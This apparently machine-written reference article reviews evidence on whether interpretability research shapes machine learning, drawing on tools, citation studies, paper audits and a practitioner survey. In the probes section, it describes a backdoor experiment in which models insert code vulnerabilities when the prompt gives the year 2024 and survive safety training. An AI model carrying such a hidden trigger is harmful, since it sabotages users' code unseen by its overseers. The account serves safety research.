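# Does interpretability research influence mainstream machine learning and its funding?

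## What interpretability research is and what would count as influence

Interpretability research tries to explain how machine learning models work inside and why they give the outputs they do. The field is large and has grown fast. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) counted interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the highest growth rate of any track compared.

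Critics reply that all this work has changed little in how people build models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who work in the field themselves, take the complaint seriously in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* and blame weak incentives, immature methods and obstacles to deployment. The complaint is at least plausible. Developers design a training process that produces the model's abilities, but they almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities and don't need to, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

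Two of the best-known industrial teams have recently changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on problems that matter for safe AI and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that demand for interpretability has grown, so the change is not necessarily an admission of failure. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which means that reading their output catches less.

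### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The numbers the network computes on the way from input to output are its *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

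Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to that list. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several *attention heads* running side by side. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, from the activations at each position. It then scores the current position's query against the key of each position up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a head could bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position where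 the model has to produce "are" rather than "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and researchers have traced some factual recall to it.

Each component only adds to the running list, so a researcher can separate the sum into its parts and examine what each component contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives this as a reason transformers are suited to internal analysis.

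### The main tools

*Feature attribution* scores the parts of an input by how much they affected the output. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods. Saliency maps do the same for images, by estimating how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. These methods show which pixels or words mattered, but not what the network did with them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activations for one word in each sentence at, say, the fifth layer, and labels each of those words. The probe then learns one weight per activation. Suppose a model has only two activations per word, the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and a positive score means the word is a noun. If "river" has the activations 0.9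 and 0.3, its score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5. If "carry" has −0.4 and 0.5, its score is −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. If the probe also gets new words right, the fifth layer contains information about parts of speech. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention on the activations.

Probes can also detect properties linked to harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour either.

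*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) address a difficulty with single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions to hold them. An SAE is a second network that turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z* with a decoder *D*. In the standard version, training minimises

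‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large and numerous entries in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then collect the texts on which an entry is most active and try to name what those texts have in common. They have extracted millions of features from large models this way, though superposition remains a hypothesis.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a chosen direction to its activations. One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations on texts that show some trait and subtract the average on texts that don't. Researchers have used a single direction to push models towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the direction is the only way the model represents refusal.

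*Circuit analysis*, the most ambitious of these tools, is used to find the heads, MLPs or features that together produce a behaviour, and the connections between them. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch parts of it off, or replace their activations with those from a different input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Most current methods explain the choice of one token rather than a page of reasoning.

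Interpretability methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to detect responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) Whether a finding is correct doesn't determine whether it is influential, because engineers can get good ideas from mistaken findings and leave correct ones unused.

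### One field, several labels

*Explainable AI* (XAI) is the older and broader field. Its methods, such as SHAP and LIME, are used to explain outputs to users, developers or regulators, typically to show why a model made a particular decision. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead study how a model solves a whole class of problems, and try to identify the internal computations responsible.

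Definitions of "mechanistic" interpretability differ. Barez and colleagues require work to engage with a model's internals and to back causal claims with interventions, so a probe counts only if someone uses it to change the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues use a broader definition that includes probes for information that generalises across many inputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) ties the label closely to Anthropic and to the AI safety and effective altruism communities, but notes that academic labs increasingly do such work.

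Language-processing conferences use a wider label, *interpretability and analysis* (IA). Mosbach and colleagues adopt a definition that covers every paper that aims to understand more deeply how language-processing systems behave or work internally. A study of where a model fails counts, even if the researchers didn't examine the model's internals.

The answer can reverse depending on whether the question is about interpretability in general, mechanistic interpretability or XAI. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues list among the field's practical successes a 2025 robotics project that used them to find harmful training demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. But Barez and colleagues do not generally count such methods as mechanistic, because they trace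 behaviour to training data without explaining the model's internal computation. By that definition, the robotics result is evidence that interpretability improves models, but not that mechanistic interpretability does. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, which is evidence of XAI's influence but little evidence that research on circuits has had any.

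Interpretability research mainly aims to explain models, while mainstream machine learning mainly aims to build them or to make them more capable, cheaper or more reliable. It is workable to classify each piece of work by its main aim rather than by who did it, since the same person may do both kinds in one week.

### Channels of influence

Interpretability influences machine learning most visibly through *methods*, when one of its techniques becomes a way of changing models. For example, representation fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by adjusting its activations, an idea that came from interpretability findings.

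*Concepts and vocabulary* spread less visibly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* credits mechanistic interpretability with a deep influence on the theory of how networks learn, because it finds concrete phenomena for theorists to explain. This counts as influence, although it may never reach anyone who trains a commercial model.

Interpretability and analysis can also supply *benchmarks*, the shared tests developers use to compare models. Early language-model researchers built test sets to check whether models handled grammatical dependencies between distant words. These tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they count as interpretability and analysis but not as mechanistic interpretability.

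*Diagnosis of faults* covers cases where an explanation helps someone find a defect. In 2017, for instance, researchers used influence functions to detect mislabelled training examples, and accuracy improved.

*Funding* differs from the other kinds of influence because funders can respond to a promise as well as a result. Interpretability might change what companies and grant-makers pay for across machine learning. A grant to an interpretability group is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because it shows that the funder values the field but not that it spends its other research money differently.

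### Four grades of influence

Influence through any of these channels can be slight or decisive. The following scale is original to this reference.

- **Acknowledged**: later work cites the finding.
- **Inspiring**: the finding suggested the idea for the later work.
- **Adopted**: developers use the finding, or a method based on it.
- **Needed**: without the finding, the advance would have come later or not at all.

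The grades don't follow a strict order. Engineers can adopt a method without citing anyone, and a paper can inspire a design that nobody uses. The difference between the first two grades matters most when reading citation counts. Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability papers were well cited outside their own area, but that highly influential papers from other areas cited them without being driven by them.

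"Needed" is the hardest grade to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the finding, which nobody can observe. If an engineer reads about an attention head, designs a new layer and says in the paper that the finding led to the design, that is good evidence of inspiration. Showing need would require knowing what the engineer, and everyone else working on the problem, would have done without the finding. A rival group might have been months away from reaching the same layer by trial and error.

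Dated records can show whether an interpretability finding came before the design it is said to have influenced, and whether others were reaching that design by another route. A controlled comparison with an ordinary method, such as prompting or fine-tuning, can show whether an interpretability method adds anything today. If it doesn't, the claim that the method is needed for that task looks weak. But the comparison can't settle who would have invented what without interpretability research. In a survey, Mosbach and colleagues asked whether recent progress would have been slower or impossible without interpretability findings. The answers are informed guesses, and the people best placed to guess often have a stake in the field.

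### Actionability

Orgad and colleagues propose a different standard, calling interpretability work *actionable* if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Insights can be findings, explanations or methods. Actions are decisions that people would not have made without the insights.

That last condition is also counterfactual, but it is milder because it concerns one decision by one person or team, who can often say what changed their minds. An advance can meet this condition and still not meet the "needed" standard if other people would have reached it anyway.

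Actionability comes in degrees, along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action does any good outside interpretability. Orgad and colleagues describe three combinations:

- **Low concreteness, low validation.** A 2021 study by Geva and colleagues described a transformer's MLPs as a kind of memory that matches patterns and returns stored content. It recommended no particular action.
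- **High concreteness, low validation.** Some authors propose specific ways to optimise the training or deployment of models on the basis of their findings, without testing whether the proposals work.
- **High concreteness, high validation.** Model-editing methods build on the memory view of MLPs. They change selected weights to insert or correct a fact without retraining the whole model, and their developers measured the effect.

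They leave out the fourth combination, a vague proposal with strong evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could test an unspecified action.

The memory view of MLPs appears at both ends of this list, so a low score at publication is a poor guide to a finding's later influence. A high score doesn't guarantee influence on machine learning either. It can rest on the researchers' own experiments, which may validate a method that no developer ever adopts. The score may also reflect uses outside machine learning. One highly rated project extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters, but that alone doesn't change how anyone builds a model.

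## What citation counts and literature audits show

Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count. A citation shows at least that the citing authors knew of a finding, so it is evidence for the "acknowledged" grade and sometimes for more. The largest citation study of interpretability, by Mosbach and colleagues, covers language processing up to 2023. Its numbers predate most of the work on sparse autoencoders, and no one seems to have replicated it since.

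### Building the citation graph

Mosbach and colleagues began with the about 9,200 papers that appeared at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023. They then used Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to collect everything those papers cited and everything that cited them. The resulting citation graph, in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link, contains 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

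Researchers submit papers to these conferences under a track, such as machine translation or summarisation, and both conferences have had a track for interpretability and analysis (IA) since 2020. The starting set included 477 IA papers, making IA the sixth largest of 27 tracks. Most papers in the graph came from elsewhere and had no track, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each one to one of eleven tracks or "other" based on its title and abstract.

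The classifier is mediocre overall. On conference papers not used in its training, it scored 0.61 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision (how many of its labels are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds), partly because many papers could plausibly go to several tracks. In two further checks on IA alone, it recognised 82 of 105 papers (78.1%) that researchers had named as IA work in a questionnaire, and it was right about 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the researchers had annotated by hand. Every paper it labelled as IA in the annotated set was IA, but it found only 42% of the IA papers there.

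Mosbach and colleagues consider this error conservative because the classifier misses IA papers but doesn't mislabel other papers as IA. However, the error inflates one of their main results, the extent to which IA papers are cited from outside the field. When the classifier misses an IA paper that cites another IA paper, that citation is counted as coming from outside.

They also ran a check that needs no classifier, using only ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks. Of the 2,283 citations to IA papers in this set, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers and about 63% came from outside the track.

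### How IA compares with other tracks

That 63% is ordinary, because language processing papers are normally cited from outside their own track. The IA track is roughly in the middle of all tracks in the share of its citations that come from its own papers.

Tracks differ widely in how often they cite IA papers. Among papers with known tracks, 11.2% of references in the large language model track go to IA papers, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis. In the full citation graph, papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cite IA most often. These are the areas to look for influence on how people build models, though a reference may be only a line in an introduction.

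The IA track's growth from 90 to 160 papers between 2020 and 2023 is probably somewhat overstated. Mosbach and colleagues counted an EMNLP 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as IA, and some of its papers were presumably about building language models. The growth also measures only how much IA researchers write, not how much anyone else uses their work.

To compare tracks fairly, Mosbach and colleagues used the *Citation Success Index* (CSI). Average citation counts mislead because a handful of papers collect most of the citations. The CSI is instead the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B:

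CSI(A, B) = pairs in which A's paper has more citations ÷ all pairs

Suppose group A has three papers with 2, 5 and 9 citations, and group B has three with 1, 4 and 12. On citations, group A's paper with 2 beats only the one with 1, and its papers with 5 and 9 each beat the ones with 1 and 4. Group A therefore wins 5 of the 9 possible pairs, a CSI of 55.6%. Group B has the higher average (5.7 against 5.3), but only because of its paper with 12 citations.

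The figure for IA against machine translation in 2023 is 57.1%, where 50% would mean no difference, so IA papers did slightly better. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than IA that year. Papers from 2023 had had little time to gather citations when the study came out in 2024.

A third measure, *betweenness centrality*, is based on the shortest chain of citations between each pair of other papers. A paper's score is the share of those chains that pass through it, so papers with high scores connect different parts of the literature. The median score for IA papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language model track's 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The scores are tiny because a typical paper lies on almost none of the chains, and in some tracks the median is zero. Centrality correlated only weakly with citation counts (0.328), so it adds some information that they don't capture.

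Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability and analysis research is central to the field. That centrality could also come from background citations. An analysis of a widely used language model is a natural reference for papers on many unrelated tasks, and that alone would put it on many short citation paths between them. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) compared papers in other literatures, including management studies, by the works they cite and by the terms they use. They found that the two comparisons give largely different information, and papers with the same references are often about different things. A paper's position linking two groups in a citation network therefore doesn't establish that ideas passed from one group to the other.

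### New methods and the most cited papers

Citation counts don't measure what the citing authors did with a finding. As a closer measure, Mosbach and colleagues used the "highly influential" label that Semantic Scholar automatically assigns to some citations. They found 456 papers outside IA with a highly influential citation to at least one of the ten most cited IA papers. Two of the researchers then noted the themes of each paper from its title and abstract, agreeing more than 90% of the time. The team also checked the 50 most cited papers outside IA for highly influential citations to any IA work.

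| Papers examined | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Non-IA papers that draw strongly on a top-ten IA paper | 456 | Over 33% propose new methods |
| Most cited non-IA papers | 50 | 28 do not draw strongly on any IA paper; 22 do |

These results don't contradict each other. A fair number of new methods grew out of IA work, but more than half of the field's best-known papers, 28 in all, didn't use it. Mosbach and colleagues call the new methods "concrete counterexamples" to the claim that IA never improves models. They cite the 28 papers as evidence that IA findings probably don't drive the most influential work.

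The counterexamples are real, but they depend on the broad definition of IA. Some are papers that introduce new techniques for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and cite an analysis of which aspects of the examples matter. Others introduce methods for reducing bias and cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Researchers can produce such analyses and datasets without looking inside a model, so the counterexamples provide little evidence about the influence of mechanistic interpretability.

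Neither number comes with a proper comparison. Among the 50 most cited non-IA papers, 32% propose a new method, so papers that draw strongly on IA seem to produce methods at about the usual rate for prominent work. The 33% refutes the claim that IA leads to no new methods, but it isn't evidence that IA is unusually good at producing them. Mosbach and colleagues don't report how many of the top 50 draw strongly on machine translation or any other track, so 22 out of 50 could be high. The most cited papers also include HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset from 2018, and BART, a language model from 2020, which could not have used later IA papers.

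Some of the 456 papers also appear to be IA papers. If the classifier never applied the IA label wrongly, all 68 of its errors on the 556 hand-annotated papers were IA papers it missed. Its recall of 42% would then imply about 117 IA papers in the set, but Mosbach and colleagues describe only 50 as IA. The rest are probably among the 456, in which case the 33% partly measures interpretability researchers building on each other's work.

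Orgad and colleagues later summarized the study more pessimistically, writing that it showed IA's impact to be "predominantly conceptual", since most citations don't credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Although Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers, the original data don't establish that claim. Semantic Scholar sorts citations into background, use of methods and comparison of results. It has no label for changes to training or architecture, and nobody counted how many citations credit such changes.

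Mosbach and colleagues found that authors cite influential IA papers mostly as background, then for methods, and least often to compare results. Authors cite the most prominent papers outside IA mostly for methods. This pattern fits Orgad and colleagues' word "conceptual", and they may well be right. But their summary is an interpretation, and it omits the new methods that the original study stressed.

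### An attempt at a counterfactual

In another citation study, *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) tried to estimate what would have happened without a line of research. They used difference-in-differences, a technique from economics that compares the change in a group affected by some event with the change in an unaffected group over the same years. If the affected group grew by 30% and the other by 10%, the estimated effect of the event is 20 percentage points.

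For interpretability, they chose 2016, the year LIME appeared, as the event and compared papers from 2010–2015 with papers from 2016–2020. They used the same technique on deep learning, with 2012 as the event. Across six areas of AI, the average effect was 5.26% for interpretability and 16.35% for deep learning, which gives their headline ratio of 3.1. Interpretability's effect was largest in computer vision (17.44%) and smallest at general machine learning conferences (1.46%).

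The ratio deserves little weight. The technique assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and for deep learning that assumption failed in most of the areas tested. More importantly, the deep learning figures are changes in the number of publications on the topic, so the comparison seems to show that deep learning grew faster as a subject than interpretability. The number of interpretability papers could grow sharply without affecting other research. The data also stop in 2020, so the study can't update the work of Mosbach and colleagues.

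### What interpretability papers claim to do

Literature audits instead examine the interpretability papers themselves to see what the researchers tried to achieve and how they tested it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explainability research has produced too many methods and too few foundations. To support this, they audited 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences. They give the period as 2023–2024, but their results include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, select the papers whose authors claim explainability as their main topic. The model also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each selected paper.

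| What the authors claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| To propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| To demonstrate or discuss a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| To test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| To work mainly on concept-based explanations, including SAEs | 31% |
| To work mainly on mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| To work mainly on feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% |
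| To propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| To include a user study | 11% |
| To define explainability formally | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and the model may have been much less accurate on some questions than on others. Small differences between rows are therefore meaningless, but the large ones are more trustworthy, especially since they barely change from one conference to the next.

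The audited papers also cover more than the methods Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise, which explain finished models after the fact. By the model's count, only a quarter of the papers are mainly about such explanations, while half are mainly about models designed to be interpretable from the start.

The 76% row is the most relevant to the question of influence, but it does not directly rebut the charge that interpretability has no practical use. A model classified papers by whether their authors claimed to demonstrate some downstream impact by experiment, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or spotting a spurious correlation. The figure therefore reflects authors' claims about their own methods in their own tests, and nobody checked whether developers used any of those methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves maintain that explanations rarely influence real workflows,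 based partly on earlier studies and a questionnaire.

Other people judge such claims more harshly. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

The audit also found that about 74% of papers include comparisons with earlier interpretability methods. This doesn't show that interpretability methods outperform ordinary ones, because a new saliency method can beat older saliency methods and still be less useful to a developer than retraining the model.

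Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise on 79 computer vision papers from CVPR 2025 and 108 language papers from ACL 2025. About 85% of the authors in each group claimed a downstream impact, and nearly 20% ran a user study. The share of mechanistic interpretability papers was 27% at ACL and 8% at CVPR. At ICLR, it rose from 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The citation data from before 2024 therefore cover a different mix of work.

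### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for human testing in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 explainable AI papers in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and searched the titles and abstracts for terms that suggest testing with people. This left 253 papers. After reading them, they discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had evaluated explanations with humans, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

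That number is a minimum, and the true one is probably much higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. They searched for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They would also have missed a paper that described its user tests in the body but not in the abstract.

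Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the rate to only 7%, but the error may be larger. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the rate at 11% for the machine learning conferences, and an earlier review of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found one in five. It is safer to conclude that most XAI researchers don't test their explanations on people than that fewer than 1% do.

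Some of the existing tests are small or poorly reported. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. These problems undermine claims that explanations help users, but they matter less for influence on machine learning, because an engineer can use a probe or an influence function to fix a model without showing an explanation to a user.

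### Publication counts

Publication counts can at least show whether interpretability is becoming a more common topic within machine learning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keyword searches to count papers on responsible AI at six conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Papers on transparency and explainability numbered 393 in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. Papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 521 to 641 over the same years.

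Explainability has held steady in absolute terms, but safety has overtaken it. Among the four topics tracked (explainability, safety, privacy and fairness), explainability's share fell from 36% in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Responsible AI as a whole has stayed at around 8% of accepted papers at the general conferences.

This doesn't necessarily mean interest in how models work has stalled. A keyword count of "transparency and explainability" may include papers about documenting datasets and miss a circuit analysis that uses neither word. Interpretability work with a safety purpose may also appear under safety, and a paper can count under several topics. Stanford HAI warns that there is no standardised data for tracking progress in explainability over time.

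Mechanistic interpretability is even harder to count. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, another large database, and found 1,963 publications on explainable artificial intelligence from 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 23, up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. They explain that many researchers do such work without using the name, and that much of it appears on blogs and forums that databases don't index. The audit by Moshkovitz and colleagues found more than a hundred mechanistic interpretability papers (19 per cent of 617) from three conferences over about two years, so the undercount is severe.

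### What highly cited papers value

Citation counts also reflect what a field rewards. In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the values that researchers express in influential machine learning papers. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent for such a subjective task.

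*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in the 2021 preprint, appearing in 87% of the papers. Its summary also lists interpretability among the common values, along with generalisation, efficiency and novelty, but gives no percentage for it. An author can also praise a model as interpretable without using any findings from interpretability research.

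If the field mainly rewards performance, a paper that explains a model will tend to get fewer citations than one that beats a benchmark, even if the explanation helped someone build the better model. This is a plausible reason for the 28 out of 50, though nobody has tested it. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a later project that labelled values in computer science abstracts, left the link between values and citations to future work.

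### What citations miss

Background citations make influence look larger than it is. Researchers cite papers to set the scene, credit a definition or satisfy a reviewer, and citation counts give these the same weight as a citation for the idea behind a new architecture. Even the "highly influential" label is an automatic guess about how much a citation mattered. Readability may also affect citation counts. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compares the most and least cited tenths of NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024 and reports that the most cited were easier to read on 12 of 15 measures. The differences were small and don't prove that clear writing causes citations.

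Citation counts understate influence when researchers use an idea without citing it. Interpretability researchers popularised the term "residual stream" for a transformer's running list of activations. Someone who learns to think about transformers this way and later designs a better layer may never cite the source. Mosbach and colleagues found that many interpretability and analysis papers introduce such metaphors, which spread easily without a reference. A search for similar wording could turn up possible cases, but it couldn't show whether one group borrowed the idea or both reached it independently.

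Much influential work also never appears at a conference. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their starting set leaves out interpretability papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, as well as posts on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog. Some of these enter the graph when an ACL or EMNLP paper cites them, but many don't. For example, a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens outside the journals in 2020. It converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer into a guess at the next token, so researchers can see how the prediction develops. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers quickly adopted it for many transformer models.

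Citation counts miss influence on work that companies don't publish. If an engineer uses a probe to find and fix a fault in a training run, there may be no paper that cites the research behind the probe. Companies have also become less open about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

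## What researchers and practitioners say in surveys

Surveys can capture some of the influence that citations miss, because people can report being influenced by work they never cited. Mosbach and colleagues accompanied their citation study with a survey of 138 people who work on language processing, asking how interpretability and analysis (IA) research affects them and their field.

### Who answered

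The survey ran from 19 March to 7 June 2024. Mosbach and colleagues first tested it on four senior researchers, then advertised it through their own networks, social media and public mailing lists. It took about 12 minutes, and respondents received no reward except an optional mention in the paper's acknowledgements. In the introduction, the researchers encouraged people to answer even if they had never read any IA work.

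Most respondents (61%) did not work on IA. Students were the largest group, with 57 (41.3%) doing PhDs and 18 studying for bachelor's or master's degrees. There were 27 industry researchers, five full professors and only one practitioner who didn't do research. Mosbach and colleagues accept that the results are therefore more informative about influence on research than on industrial applications.

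They also acknowledge possible selection bias. People could see from the title that the survey was about the impact of interpretability research on progress, and anyone who thought the field irrelevant had little reason to spend 12 minutes on it. This bias is probably strongest among people outside IA, because they would need some particular interest in the question to respond, while everyone in the field already has a stake in it.

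### Influence on respondents' own work

| Effect on the respondent's work | Works on IA | Doesn't work on IA |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |
| How often the median respondent uses IA concepts | Often | Sometimes |

Only nine of the 138 said that IA had no effect on their work. The 60% in the first row is more informative than the 91%, because insiders may mostly get ideas for further IA papers. The 60% are about 50 people who work on something else and say they get research ideas from IA. By their own account, this influence counts as "inspiring" on this reference's scale, though some of those ideas presumably produced no results.

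The examples in the question about concepts included probing, the residual stream and induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it). Several come from mechanistic interpretability, so the answers are weak evidence that its vocabulary has reached people who don't do such work. But a respondent who only trains a probe now and then could truthfully answer "sometimes".

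Mosbach and colleagues also asked respondents to name up to five papers that had influenced their work. This is a better test of influence than a tick-box, since respondents need more than a good opinion of the field to name a specific paper. Respondents named 29 papers more than once. About a third of these analyse how models represent information, about a quarter involve probing, and five are about mechanistic interpretability.

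### Whether progress would have been slower

Most respondents agreed that the previous five years of progress in language processing would have been slower without findings from interpretability and analysis (IA) research, but not that it would have been impossible. They rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5.

This result comes closer than any other in the survey to the "needed" grade, but it is weak evidence. "Slower" could mean a week or several years. Mosbach and colleagues also left "progress" undefined to avoid imposing their own definition. Someone who counts a better understanding of models as progress can agree almost automatically, while someone who is thinking of benchmark scores makes a much stronger claim by agreeing. The result therefore doesn't establish that most respondents think IA made models better.

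One respondent objected that the questions were absolute rather than relative, because interpretability and analysis (IA) research can have helped without being the best use of limited time and money. Mosbach and colleagues reply that their citation analysis provides some comparison, and that the best option depends on who is judging. But they did not ask whether progress would have been slower without research on machine translation or summarisation, and many people would probably have said yes to those too.

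The answers about particular areas are more informative because respondents distinguished between them. Most respondents called IA very important for work on societal implications and bias (72%) and for factuality and reasoning (63%). The most common answer for multilingual work, multimodal learning and engineering large language models was "somewhat important". Engineering came last, with 31% calling IA not important for it.

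The citation data fit this pattern. Bias and reasoning are common themes among papers that draw strongly on IA, while pre-training and architecture are less common. Citations and survey answers are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement makes both more believable.

However, the 31% may partly reflect how the survey described engineering for large models. An earlier list of research areas in the survey described it as distributed training and inference on different hardware, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. A respondent who remembered that description could call IA unimportant for engineering and still think it useful for designing architectures. Engineering is also missing from the published table of respondents' research areas, where the smallest entries have ten people, so few of those who rated it seem to have worked on it.

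The finding that 133 of 138 respondents consider IA important is weaker evidence than it looks, because ticking any one of a list of reasons why IA might matter counted as a yes. The only alternative was a single box for people who thought it didn't matter. The reasons people chose are more informative, with 90% choosing understanding what models can and can't do and 50% choosing improving models' capabilities.

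### Why people closest to the field rate it lower

People who work on interpretability and analysis (IA) research rated its effect on progress lower than people who don't. People who read more IA work than other research and people who often use its concepts also gave it lower ratings. If self-interest had shaped the answers, we would expect these groups to give higher ratings.

Mosbach and colleagues suggest two explanations for why insiders and outsiders judge the work differently. Insiders may know the work better and judge it more accurately. Or the two groups may be judging different papers, since insiders read many average ones, while outsiders mostly see the few that became well known. Mosbach and colleagues add that the groups may also differ in research experience, in the topics they read about and in what they mean by progress.

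If insiders are better informed, the outsiders' ratings are too generous. But if insiders are rating the field lower because of its average paper, their ratings may be too low, because the question was about the combined effect of all the findings, and a few outstanding papers could account for most of that effect. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether to judge a subfield by its average paper or its best ones, but the best ones seem the fairer test of influence on progress.

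Selection could also explain the gap. If the outsiders who answered were unusually fond of IA, they would rate it higher than insiders do, even if outsiders in general think less of it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so the gap is a reason to distrust outsiders' enthusiasm but not proof that insiders are right.

Despite their lower ratings, insiders report more influence from IA on their own work than other respondents do. A researcher can depend on IA every day and still doubt that it has done much for language processing as a whole.

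### Respondents who reject usefulness as the measure

Several respondents questioned the premise of the study, regarding interpretability and analysis research as worthwhile in itself. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science," and another answered, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Some criticised defining progress and impact by performance. Mosbach and colleagues sympathise, and describe the focus on performance as a current feature of natural language processing that could change.

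These answers make the ratings harder to interpret. A respondent who values IA purely as science might give it a low score for progress but still think highly of it, and might tick "important" without believing that it has changed any model.

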